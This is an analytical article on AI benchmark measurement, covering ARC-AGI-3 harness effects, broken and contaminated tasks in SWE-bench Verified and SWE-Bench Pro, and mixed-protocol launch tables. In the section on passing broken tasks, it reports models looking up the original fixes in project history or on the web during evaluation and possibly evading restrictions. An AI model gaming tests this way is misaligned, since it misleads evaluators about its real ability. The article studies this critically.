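In each game, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones, so a player has to remember what it has learned. Official scores for frontier models come from 55 "semi-private" games. Another 25 are public, and ARC Prize reserves 55 more for its annual competition.

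The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. ARC Prize had 10 members of the public try each game. For each level, it took the median number of actions among the people who completed it as the human baseline, h. A model that completes the level in a actions scores

min(1.15, h/a)²

The score squares the ratio of baseline actions to the model's actions, so a model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. ARC Prize stops a run at five times the baseline, so a model that finishes a level just before the cutoff gets 4%. Thinking between moves does not lower the score.

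Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the first level makes up about 5% of the score and the last about 29%. A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a model cannot make up for unfinished levels with very short solutions to others. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

A typical person would score well below 100%. ARC Prize describes every game as solvable by humans because at least two of its ten testers finished each one, but many testers did not. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

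### What the July harness left out

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May 2026, gives early scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. ARC Prize attributed these low scores to the models, which noticed what a key did but did not turn it into a general rule, mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris, and sometimes completed a level without learning anything useful for the next.

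GPT-5.6 Sol did better, with an official score of 7.8%, but OpenAI still found this surprisingly low. Its researchers looked at the model's attempts and traced much of the trouble to the harness. Sol reasons privately before each reply, and the harness discarded that reasoning after every action. Suppose the model had worked out that pressing a key rotates an object and that the object must match a pattern elsewhere on the grid. After pressing the key, it could see the move and any brief note in its reply, but not the reasoning behind the move, so it had to work out the game again.

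The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Each picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only about 42 pictures fit. One level of the public game vc33 takes people about 50 actions, so the harness could drop messages from the start of a level before the model finished it.

These limits explain some of ARC Prize's observations better than others. GPT-5.5 kept reconsidering what kind of game it was playing, even after it had identified the right mechanism, as one would expect if its reasoning was discarded every turn. Forgetting is a poor explanation for Opus 4.7's error in one game, where it completed the first level with a mistaken theory of what a click did and then kept applying that theory on the second level.

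### What the two settings change

With retained reasoning, each new request to the model includes its private reasoning from earlier turns. After the model makes a guess about the game and acts, it receives the new grid along with that guess and can check whether the result fits. OpenAI found that with this setting, Sol spent less time thinking before each action and followed more coherent strategies.

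Retained reasoning takes up space, so long games still outgrow the context window. Compaction deals with this by replacing earlier context with a summary, as it did in the UK AI Security Institute's long runs. A rule the model discovered on the first level can stay in the summary after the moves that revealed it are gone, whereas the July harness would eventually have dropped both. Compaction also frees space in the window, and OpenAI says models perform slightly worse when it is nearly full.

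On the public games, the two settings together raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to about a sixth. The increase is equivalent to full marks on about six more of the 25 games. Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI did not report a score for either setting alone, so it is unclear which one mattered more.

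On the public games, the settings raised Sol's score from 13.3% with the official harness to 38.3%. Sol's 7.8% score comes from the semi-private games, so it is not the baseline for that gain. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* puts the 38.3% next to both the 7.8% and Claude Opus 5's official score of 30.2%. If the settings had raised the semi-private score by the same factor, Sol would have scored about 22% there, still behind Opus 5.

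That estimate is very rough, because even the relative difficulty of the two sets is unclear. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls the public games "materially easier", but ARC Prize says in the November copy of its testing policy that they are harder than the semi-private ones. Sol's two scores in the official harness fit the paper's description.

### ARC Prize tests both harnesses

ARC Prize itself ran GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own features for managing context, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at six levels of reasoning effort.

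| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

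The headline score of 62.7% was at max effort, and the 99.9% was at high effort. This difference hardly matters, because the model scored at least 96.7% with the adapter at every effort level. The adapter runs also cost less at every level, so extra spending cannot explain their higher scores. Sonnet 4.5's parallel attempts and o3's expensive run on ARC-AGI-1 raised scores by using more computation, whereas the adapter raised scores while using less.

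Costs in the Standard harness suggest that this is because a model that does not understand a game makes many unproductive moves, each of which costs money. Astra's most expensive run there used no reasoning effort, and its cheapest used the most. Where both harnesses solved a game at the same effort level, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast. That comparison covers 167 of 480 possible combinations of game and effort level, and excludes the games that only the adapter solved.

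Retained reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole gain. With effort set to "none", Astra presumably had little or no private reasoning to retain, yet the adapter added 61.5 points. Compaction may have produced most of that gain.

Astra also scored twice as high in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort as with low effort, which is odd. One possible reason is that a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. The difference could also be luck, since ARC Prize runs each configuration only once. For the same reason, the 1.3-point difference between high and max effort in the adapter means little.

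All twelve runs cost more than the $10,000 per run that ARC Prize's testing policy allows. The same limit had kept o3's expensive run off an earlier leaderboard. Even the 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, compared with about $13 per attempted game for human testers, before bonuses.

### Did the Standard harness change?

OpenAI put Astra's 99.9% at the top of its launch announcement, and many readers saw it next to Sol's 7.8%. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage compared the two scores without mentioning the harnesses. It now compares Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 62.7%, since both come from ARC Prize's own harness, though that harness may not have been the same in both tests.

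In April, ARC Prize told models in its prompt that their entire reply would be carried to the next turn. A model could therefore leave itself notes in its reply, but not in its private reasoning. OpenAI gave a consistent account in July, but added that old messages, and presumably the notes in them, disappeared after 175,000 characters.

By September, ARC Prize described a Standard harness in which a model carries the notes it chooses "throughout the environment", meaning for the whole game. If that description is accurate, the notes no longer disappear when the conversation gets long. Neither the September post nor the testing policy mentions a change or states whether the harness still drops old messages.

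ARC Prize described the Provider Adapter as new in a 3 September post, which Marcus (2026) reproduces in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. The notes on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* did not distinguish between harnesses in June, but by September ARC Prize was labelling each result as Standard or Provider Adapter.

If changes to the Standard harness between the two tests made high scores easier to get, the rise from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% is an upper estimate of the new model's contribution. Most of the rise probably still comes from the model, because Astra still had to decide what to write down and lost the rest of its reasoning. Running Sol again in the September harness would show how much of the rise came from the harness.

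### The November scores

GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported on 18 November. It used the adapter. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives its Standard score as 70.3%.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not listed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
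| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

With the adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon are 2.5 points apart, and neither has much room to improve. In the more restricted Standard harness, they are 20.5 points apart, so it still separates the best models, although part of that gap may reflect their skill at taking notes. Comparing GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% with Fable 5.2's 81.2% is also misleading, because Fable 5.2 scores higher in the only harness in which both have a score.

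### The case for each harness

ARC Prize wants its official scores to show how a model handles a task that nobody has prepared it for, so it gives every model the same short prompt and no tools. Early tests convinced it that custom harnesses would undermine this goal. Researchers had built harnesses around three public games, and ARC Prize then tried them on the full public set. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. A high score with such a harness may largely reflect how well its designers anticipated the game.

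This is good evidence against harnesses with strategies for particular games, but little evidence against retained reasoning or compaction. OpenAI developed those for its products, and neither contains any information about ARC-AGI-3. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize and designed the benchmark, rejected harnesses custom-made for the test in his reply to OpenAI, reported by The Decoder, but accepted general settings that every API customer can use. He acknowledged that using different settings for different developers could make comparisons less fair, but thought this acceptable if the settings and costs were clear.

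ARC Prize's original rules support the same conclusion. They count everything that happens behind a developer's API as part of the model, including tool use, and the *ARC-AGI-3* paper predicts that the best general ideas from harnesses will end up behind the API. If OpenAI's servers had kept Sol's reasoning automatically, the official score would have included the benefit. It is hard to see why the same feature should be excluded just because the evaluator has to turn it on.

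OpenAI mainly argues that it trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning and runs them that way in ChatGPT and Codex. On this view, the July harness tested Sol under conditions it had not been trained for and that few users would encounter. OpenAI recommends comparing models with tests that use retained reasoning and compaction. It has a commercial interest in this advice, which also promotes its newer Responses API, and it does not explain how to set up other companies' models fairly.

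A shared interface can also be unfair. The Decoder suggests that ARC Prize may have used an older type of API for OpenAI's models, without features that Anthropic's API already offered. If so, Sol's 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2% were not directly comparable, even though both were official scores.

For developers who plan to use OpenAI's recommended settings, the adapter score is the better guide to how Astra will handle similar new games. TNW objects that an assembled system achieved the 99.9%, while OpenAI sells a model. But TNW also notes that the adapter uses documented features that any developer can call, so customers can buy the system's parts. By contrast, Anthropic's 82.0% for Sonnet 4.5 relied on an internal scoring model.

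The Standard score is more relevant to a developer whose software passes on only the visible messages. It tests whether a model can learn a game and write down what it will need later. Astra was unusually good at this. ARC Prize found that it had invented a compact shorthand for object positions, the rules it had found and the moves it still had to make. The human testers did not need such notes to remember what they had just been thinking, so the adapter is arguably closer to the conditions behind the human baseline.

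Neither score shows that Astra can learn every task as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize pointed out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and declined to call Astra artificial general intelligence.

### Harness effects on other systems

The effect extends beyond OpenAI's models. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, which officially scored 30.2%, completed every level in a harness that Nvidia built. This does not necessarily mean it would score 100%, because the score also depends on how efficiently a model completes each level.

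*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which an open model records confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files that persist beyond its context window. The system ran on a single graphics card for nine hours and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition. That is higher than GPT-6 Astra's Standard score, but Frieder built the system for this benchmark and let it write code, and the competition has its own games and rules. Frieder attributes the score to many design and training choices together, so the result does not show how much the files contributed.

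Harness effects are smaller on SWE-bench Verified. In Epoch AI's comparison, they were at most 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Switching to OpenAI's Responses API, part of the change that tripled Sol's score, improved SWE-bench Verified results by at most 3%, according to OpenAI figures that Epoch cites. This is likely because much of a model's work on a programming task is saved outside its memory. An agent that has lost its reasoning can reread the files it edited and rerun the tests, but the grid in ARC-AGI-3 contains no record of the rules a player has worked out.

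Epoch also found that the harness matters most for weaker models. Astra partly fits this pattern, since the adapter helped it least at max effort, where it was already strongest. A plain harness may therefore exaggerate the gap between a strong model and a weak one that would have caught up with better software. But tuning a harness separately for each model can overstate a model's ability, just as tuning a prompt on the test questions can.

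## Changes of version: SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

The test can also change, sometimes under the same name. OpenAI released the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Since then, developers have left out some of the tasks, and evaluators have changed how they run the rest. In February 2026, OpenAI gave up the test and recommended a harder one, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation less than five months later.

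### Missing tasks

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Developers usually leave tasks out for technical reasons, such as tests that need network access. Leaving these tasks out is fairer than counting them as failures, but the score then covers a slightly different set of tasks.

A model that scores 70% on 477 tasks solves 334 of them. On all 500, it would score 66.8% if it failed the remaining 23 and 71.4% if it solved them all. Another model that scores 71% on the full set could therefore be 4.2 points ahead or 0.4 points behind.

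Neither extreme is likely. Of the 16 tasks that Epoch itself leaves out, models had solved 11 at least once in runs on another leaderboard. The true difference is probably a point or less, which matters only when two models' scores are about that close. Anthropic later repaired the tasks it had skipped and used all 500.

### Same tasks, new harness

On 12 February 2026, Epoch replaced its harness, test environments and token limits together and named the result version 2.0.0. The tasks stayed the same, but Epoch says scores improved significantly. It re-ran key models, and its default graph now shows only results from the new version. Its change log does not give old and new scores side by side, so readers cannot tell how much each model gained or which change helped most.

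Some of the improvement may come from editing tools that more models can operate. An earlier review, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), found that some models often could not operate the tools in Epoch's harness at the time. A model that cannot edit files fails the task however well it understands the bug. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 33% in that harness, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different one. Version 2.0.0 offers editing tools in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use, which many other developers have adopted.

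Epoch's scores can still differ from the developers' own. gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives 68% for GPT-5.1 in the new version, while OpenAI reported 76.3%.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

Eleven days after Epoch's update, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. It cited faulty tests and contamination.

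OpenAI looked for faulty tests in the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they found. They judged 82 of the tasks (59.4%) to be so flawed that even an excellent programmer would find them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests are too strict about details that the task description leaves open. One task is to change pylint, a tool that checks Python code, and its tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the description, so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails. In another 26, the tests check for behaviour outside the task. For example, the original fix for one task dealt with three separate bugs in the mathematics library SymPy. The tests cover all three, but the task description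 includes only one. The remaining seven tasks have other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because o3 often failed them. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. Brand and Denain had put the rate at only 5% to 10% in 2025, after examining 40 tasks. Their pool was smaller than OpenAI's because it included only tasks that none of the five leading systems could solve. Neither audit would have found many tests that are too lenient, because models tend to pass those.

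OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One task, from the web framework Django, requires a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description does not specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django added such a parameter around version 4.1. A programmer might know this today, but the information was not available to the programmer who wrote the original fix.

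OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task for up to 15 turns, trying different prompts to elicit what they had memorized. GPT-5 could see the original fix, so a second model checked that it had not revealed too much to the models it was questioning. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the description and fix for one Django task from only the task's identifier. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment word for word from the code around another fix.

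This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the answers, but it does not show how many points this added to their scores, because a model may remember a fix that it could also have worked out. The 82 tasks that OpenAI judged flawed give a better indication. Claude Fable 5 later scored 95.0%, which leaves only about 25 failures, so it must have passed at least 57 of the flawed tasks.

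### From 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months

OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI had released in September 2025. The new test was meant to be harder and less exposed to contamination. According to Brand and Denain, about 90% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and nearly half come from Django. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, with original fixes that change an average of 107 lines in four files. Human experts added a list of requirements to each task so that the hidden tests would not depend on unstated details.

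The 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro come from projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version of the code to share it on the same terms. Scale expected these licences to discourage model developers from training on the code. Another 276 tasks come from the private code of startups, and Scale holds back the rest.

According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The two scores come from very different protocols. GPT-5 set the first in Scale's harness, while Wombatech's *SWE-bench Pro* attributes the second to Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's own harness.

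When Scale AI produced the 23.3% score, it also stopped each attempt after 50 turns or $2 of spending. Scale acknowledges in the notes in the benchmark's code repository, *SWE-Bench Pro*, that this held the models back. It then removed the spending limit and allowed 250 turns. GPT-5 scored 36.3% in Scale's initial results under these conditions, and Scale's leaderboard now lists 41.8%.

The same model gained 18.5 points on the same public tasks, nearly a third of the 57-point rise. The higher scores are for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, so part of the gain comes from that if the first run used a lower setting. Either way, a graph that starts at 23.3% overstates the improvement from newer models, because GPT-5 could already have scored higher.

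Mixing the two sets of limits can also exaggerate the effect of contamination. GPT-5 scored 14.9% on the startups' private code. Morph's *SWE-bench Pro* lists this next to the 41.8% from the public tasks, which suggests that the model loses 27 points on code it cannot have seen. In Scale's own comparison, which apparently used the tight limits for both sets of tasks, GPT-5 fell from 23.1% to 14.9%, a loss of 8 points. Some of that loss may be because the private code is harder.

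The choice of harness can even reverse the order of two models. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) tested several models in Terminus-2, a plain harness in which the model can only type commands. The table comes from *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, which also gives results for OpenAI's models in Codex, the company's coding tool.

| Model | Developer's score | Codex | Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
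| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 54.7% | 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | – | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 50.7% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6% | – | 51.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4% | 52.1% | 37.4% |

GPT-5.4 leads Opus 4.6 by 4.3 points in the developers' scores but trails it by 6.2 points when both run in the same plain harness. OpenAI's models score much lower without Codex, while Anthropic's do as well or better in the plain harness.

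### The second audit

The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 random tasks from the test. The most common fault was tests that were too lenient. For example, one task requires the model to let people join a web forum with an invitation and no email address, but its tests always supply an address. Another task's tests require the wrong answer because Scale copied them from the project before its developers noticed a bug.

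OpenAI published its own audit in July. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious, based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents inspected the code and ran the tests, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public tasks). In the other, five engineers examined each task, and they judged 249 broken (34.1%).

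Some of the faults persisted despite the added requirements. In one task, the instructions specify one space at the start of a line in a table of contents, but the tests require two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and called for new tests written by experienced developers, but did not name a replacement (The Decoder, *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*). Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, had already removed the benchmark from its index of coding agents in June.

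### How a model can pass a broken task

If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model can score 80.3% only by passing some of the broken ones. That score means about 587 passes and 144 failures out of 731 tasks. Even if all 144 failures were on broken tasks, the model must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the first review judged broken, or 105 of the 249 from the second. Broken tasks therefore contributed at least about 8 points to the score by the first review's count, or 14 by the second's.

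Broken tasks contributed only this minimum if the model solved every sound task. If it passed broken and sound tasks at the same rate, broken tasks contributed 22 to 27 points. The minimum rises with the score. Morph lists 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5. If Anthropic measured this on the original 731 tasks, at least 17 to 24 points came from broken ones.

Lenient tests are the simplest explanation, since a model can pass them with an incomplete fix. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in the original SWE-bench, where some patches passed without resolving the issue. But lenient tests cannot explain all the passes. OpenAI's engineers named them as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, about 69 tasks, so at least 36 passes were on tasks they considered broken mainly for some other reason.

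A model can pass an overly strict test by guessing the detail that the description leaves out. Projects tend to name things consistently, so the surrounding code may suggest the right name. The model may also remember the original fix from training, or find it during the evaluation. Some containers still held the project's later history, including the fix, as with IQuest-Coder on the older SWE-bench. CAIS replaced that history with a blank one and blocked access to GitHub, but warns that stronger models may find other ways around the restrictions.

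Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, measured how much such lookups affect scores. Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix from the project's history or the web in 63% of the tasks it passed (Hyrax, 2026). When Cursor blocked both sources, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Tasks with lookups made up about 55 points of the original score, but the score fell by only 14 points, so the model could apparently have passed roughly three out of four of those tasks without looking up the fix.

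The 8 to 14 points therefore do not measure how much the score was inflated. A correct fix also passes a lenient test, so a pass on such a test may be deserved. Overly strict tests also lower scores by rejecting correct fixes. According to Morph, an audit by the company Datacurve found that the graders accepted 8.5% of incorrect solutions and rejected 24% of correct ones. At those rates, a model that solves most tasks would lose more points from grading errors than it would gain.

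### Joining old and new scores

Whether scores from before and after a change belong on the same trend line depends on what changed.

Cognition's coding test FrontierCode shows why subtracting a fixed number of points does not make scores comparable between versions when the questions are new. For version 2.0, Cognition wrote larger tasks and raised the standard for a good solution. Its *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives scores for the same six models on both versions.

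| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |

SWE-2 came third on the old version and last on the new one. If it had lost 9 points, as Opus 5.5 did, it would have scored about 41% on the new version, but it scored 17 points lower than that. Scores changed just as unevenly between SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. In Morph's list of developers' scores, four models that scored within half a point of each other on Verified range from 54.2% to 59.0% on Pro.

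Running older models on the new test is still worthwhile. The two sets of scores remain separate, but comparing the models that appear in both shows whether their ranking holds and whether the new test separates models that scored about the same on the old one. With enough shared models, an evaluator could also estimate each task's difficulty and place both tests on one scale, although this works only if the tests measure much the same ability.

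If the evaluator repaired only some of the tasks, it can compare old and new scores on the tasks that stayed the same. This needs no new runs if the evaluator kept the result for each task, because it can recalculate every old score on those tasks alone. If only a task's hidden tests changed, the evaluator can grade the saved patches again. If the description changed, the models have to try the task again because they worked from different instructions the first time.

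In September 2026, Scale released SWE-Bench Pro V2, with 642 validated public tasks instead of 731. If V2 only removed 89 tasks and left the others unchanged, a model that passed 587 of the original tasks would score between 77.6% (if it had passed all 89) and 91.4% (if it had failed them all). Narrowing that range would require the results for each task. V2 also keeps the agent offline, so a new run would differ from an old one in more than the task list.

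According to Morph, Scale reports that the original fixes pass all 642 tasks. This rules out tasks that nobody could pass, but it is little evidence of whether the tests are too strict or too lenient. The original fix for pylint uses the name `get_annotation`, so it would pass the test that rejects other correct solutions.

When only the running conditions have changed, scores from before and after should not be plotted on the same line, even though the questions are identical. In this case, re-running old models solves the problem completely, because the new scores can replace the old ones. Epoch replaced the scores of the models it re-ran under version 2.0.0. Evaluators cannot use the gain for one model instead of re-running another, because gains differ between models. CAIS found gaps between Terminus-2 and Codex that ranged from 4 points for GPT-5.4 to 25 for GPT-5. Evaluators also have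 to re-run old models before their developers withdraw them.

### Continuity or an audit trail

Epoch now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" but continues to run it, and there is a good case for doing so. A new test has no past scores, so if evaluators switch whenever they find faults, nobody can measure progress over more than a year or two. A faulty task that every model fails lowers all their scores equally, so the differences between them don't change. Morph adds that the test is cheap to run and still distinguishes weak models from strong ones.

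This argument is convincing for mid-range scores, since faulty tasks have little to do with a rise from 30% to 60% on SWE-bench Verified. It is less convincing for a rise from 84% to 95%, because OpenAI judged most of the remaining tasks flawed, and a model can gain on them by guessing or remembering. Contamination also grows as more discussion of the tasks reaches the training data, so comparing a new model with an old one does not cancel it out.

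Developers know about this problem. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites footnotes about memorisation in the announcements of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which still reported SWE-Bench Pro scores. Ganhotra argues for "no leaderboard without an audit trail", a rule that would require anyone who publishes a score to disclose how people reviewed the tasks, what was removed, which unstated details the tests require, and what was done to prevent leaks. The publisher would also report a separate score for any part of the test that is cleaner than the rest.

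The second score would be especially useful for linking versions. OpenAI published the results of its audits but not its verdict on each task, as Ganhotra points out. If it had released those verdicts, anyone with stored results for SWE-Bench Pro could have recalculated every old score without the broken tasks and continued the trend on the remaining 480 to 530 tasks.

Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on one such benchmark, Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, without describing the tasks or how it had checked them. Outsiders cannot audit such a test, although its secrecy helps keep the answers out of other companies' training data.

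An audit trail would not settle every dispute, since reviewers disagree about which tasks are broken. OpenAI's two reviews differed by 49 tasks, so cleaner subsets based on each list would give different scores. Publishing the unstated details would also reveal to future models what the hidden tests require. This is a serious problem for a new test, but a minor one for SWE-bench Verified, whose original fixes have been public for years.

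## Comparison tables: the model launches of September 2026

Developers usually launch a model with a table of its scores next to those of rival models. Between 1 and 3 September 2026, four companies published such tables: Anthropic for Claude Fable 5.1, Google for Gemini 3.8 Flash, Meta for Muse Spark 1.3 and OpenAI for GPT-6 Astra. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compared these tables and found many rows that mixed a company's own results with scores copied from rivals or public leaderboards. Readers can easily mistake such a row for a single experiment that tested all the models under one protocol.

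### DeepSWE in four launches

Marie's main example is DeepSWE, a programming test from Datacurve. Version 1.1 has 113 tasks from 91 projects in five programming languages. According to *DeepSWE*, the solutions need 5.5 times as much code as those in SWE-Bench Pro, and the hidden tests check what the software does, not how the programmer wrote it. Testing behavior should prevent many of the overly strict tests that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

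The four new models scored 67.4% (Fable 5.1), 73.7% (Gemini 3.8 Flash), 75.4% (Muse Spark 1.3) and 74.1% (GPT-6 Astra). No company's table contains all four. Anthropic's launch table has no DeepSWE row, and the other three give these scores:

| Model | Google's table | Meta's table | OpenAI's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | – | 75.4% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 74.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 74.0% | 73.7% |
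| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.7% | – | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.7% | 73.0% | 72.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | – | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | 67.4% |

The conditions behind Meta's 75.4% are the clearest. Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026) reports that Meta ran the model through its own API at "max" reasoning effort in mini-swe-agent, the simple harness that Datacurve uses for every model on its public leaderboard. Meta took the rival scores from that leaderboard, which shows whole numbers, so the 74.0% and 73.0% in Meta's table are probably 74% and 73% with a zero added. Muse Spark 1.3 was not on the leaderboard on 4 September, and Meta gave no error range for its score.

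Customers could not use the configuration that scored 75.4%. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reported on launch day that Meta was holding back the max setting for further safety tests. TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding* points out that companies had to use the "xhigh" setting instead, for which Meta's table gives no DeepSWE score.

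Google reported a DeepSWE score of 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Datacurve's leaderboard listed the model at 74% with high effort, which is the same score after rounding, so Google's run probably also used mini-swe-agent. According to Marie, Google took its rivals' scores from the leaderboard.

OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra in its research environment or through its API and did not name the harness it used for DeepSWE. According to a note under the table, scores are "the maximum at any effort", which is similar to reporting the best of several runs. If a model performs equally well at six effort levels and each score has a standard error of 1.5 points, the highest of the six will be about 1.9 points too high on average. If higher effort does help, the maximum is a fair description of the best setting, but it still includes some luck.

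The 67.4% for Fable 5.1 matches a score in Anthropic's system card, and OpenAI repeated it without naming the harness. Two older Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, scored higher. Anthropic's safeguards may explain part of the gap. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored 60.9%. Nobody has published that comparison for DeepSWE.

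### Two benchmarks, several scores for Opus 5

Each model's DeepSWE scores differ by at most 0.3 points between tables. The differences on two other benchmarks are far too large for rounding or chance to explain.

OSWorld 2.0 tests how well an agent operates a computer. Its partial score gives credit for unfinished tasks, and its strict score counts only complete ones. These are the partial scores for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol:

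| Table | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75.4% | – | – |
| Google | 75.4% | 62.6% | 12.8 |
| OpenAI | 70.2% | 65.7% | 4.5 |
| Meta | 68.3% | 62.7% | 5.6 |

The version of the test is part of the cause. *Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1 Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026) reports that Anthropic used task files from August 2026 that differ from earlier releases, and left competitors out of this row because their published scores were not comparable. OpenAI adds in a footnote that Anthropic modified both the tasks and the grading. OpenAI's row also uses an August version, but includes only the tasks that work without internet access. Its score for Opus 5 comes from the benchmark's creators, who ran the model under the official settings.

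Google acknowledges in its methodology, as Marie describes it, that it took the 75.4% directly from Anthropic's announcement, so it made the comparison that Anthropic had avoided. Its 62.6% for Sol is almost the same as Meta's figure and probably comes from an earlier release of the tasks. If so, much of the 12.8-point gap reflects the change of version. The mistake did not help Google. *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026) lists Google's own model at 59.0% in that row, which would have looked closer to Opus 5's result if Google had used either of the lower scores.

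The source of Meta's 68.3% for Opus 5 is less clear. According to Tenten, Meta's methodology allows scores from its own runs, official leaderboards and rivals' announcements, and the table in *Muse Spark 1.3* does not show which of these Meta used. Meta's rule is to choose the highest comparable score. It may have considered Anthropic's 75.4% not comparable, or finished the table before Anthropic published that score, one day before the table came out.

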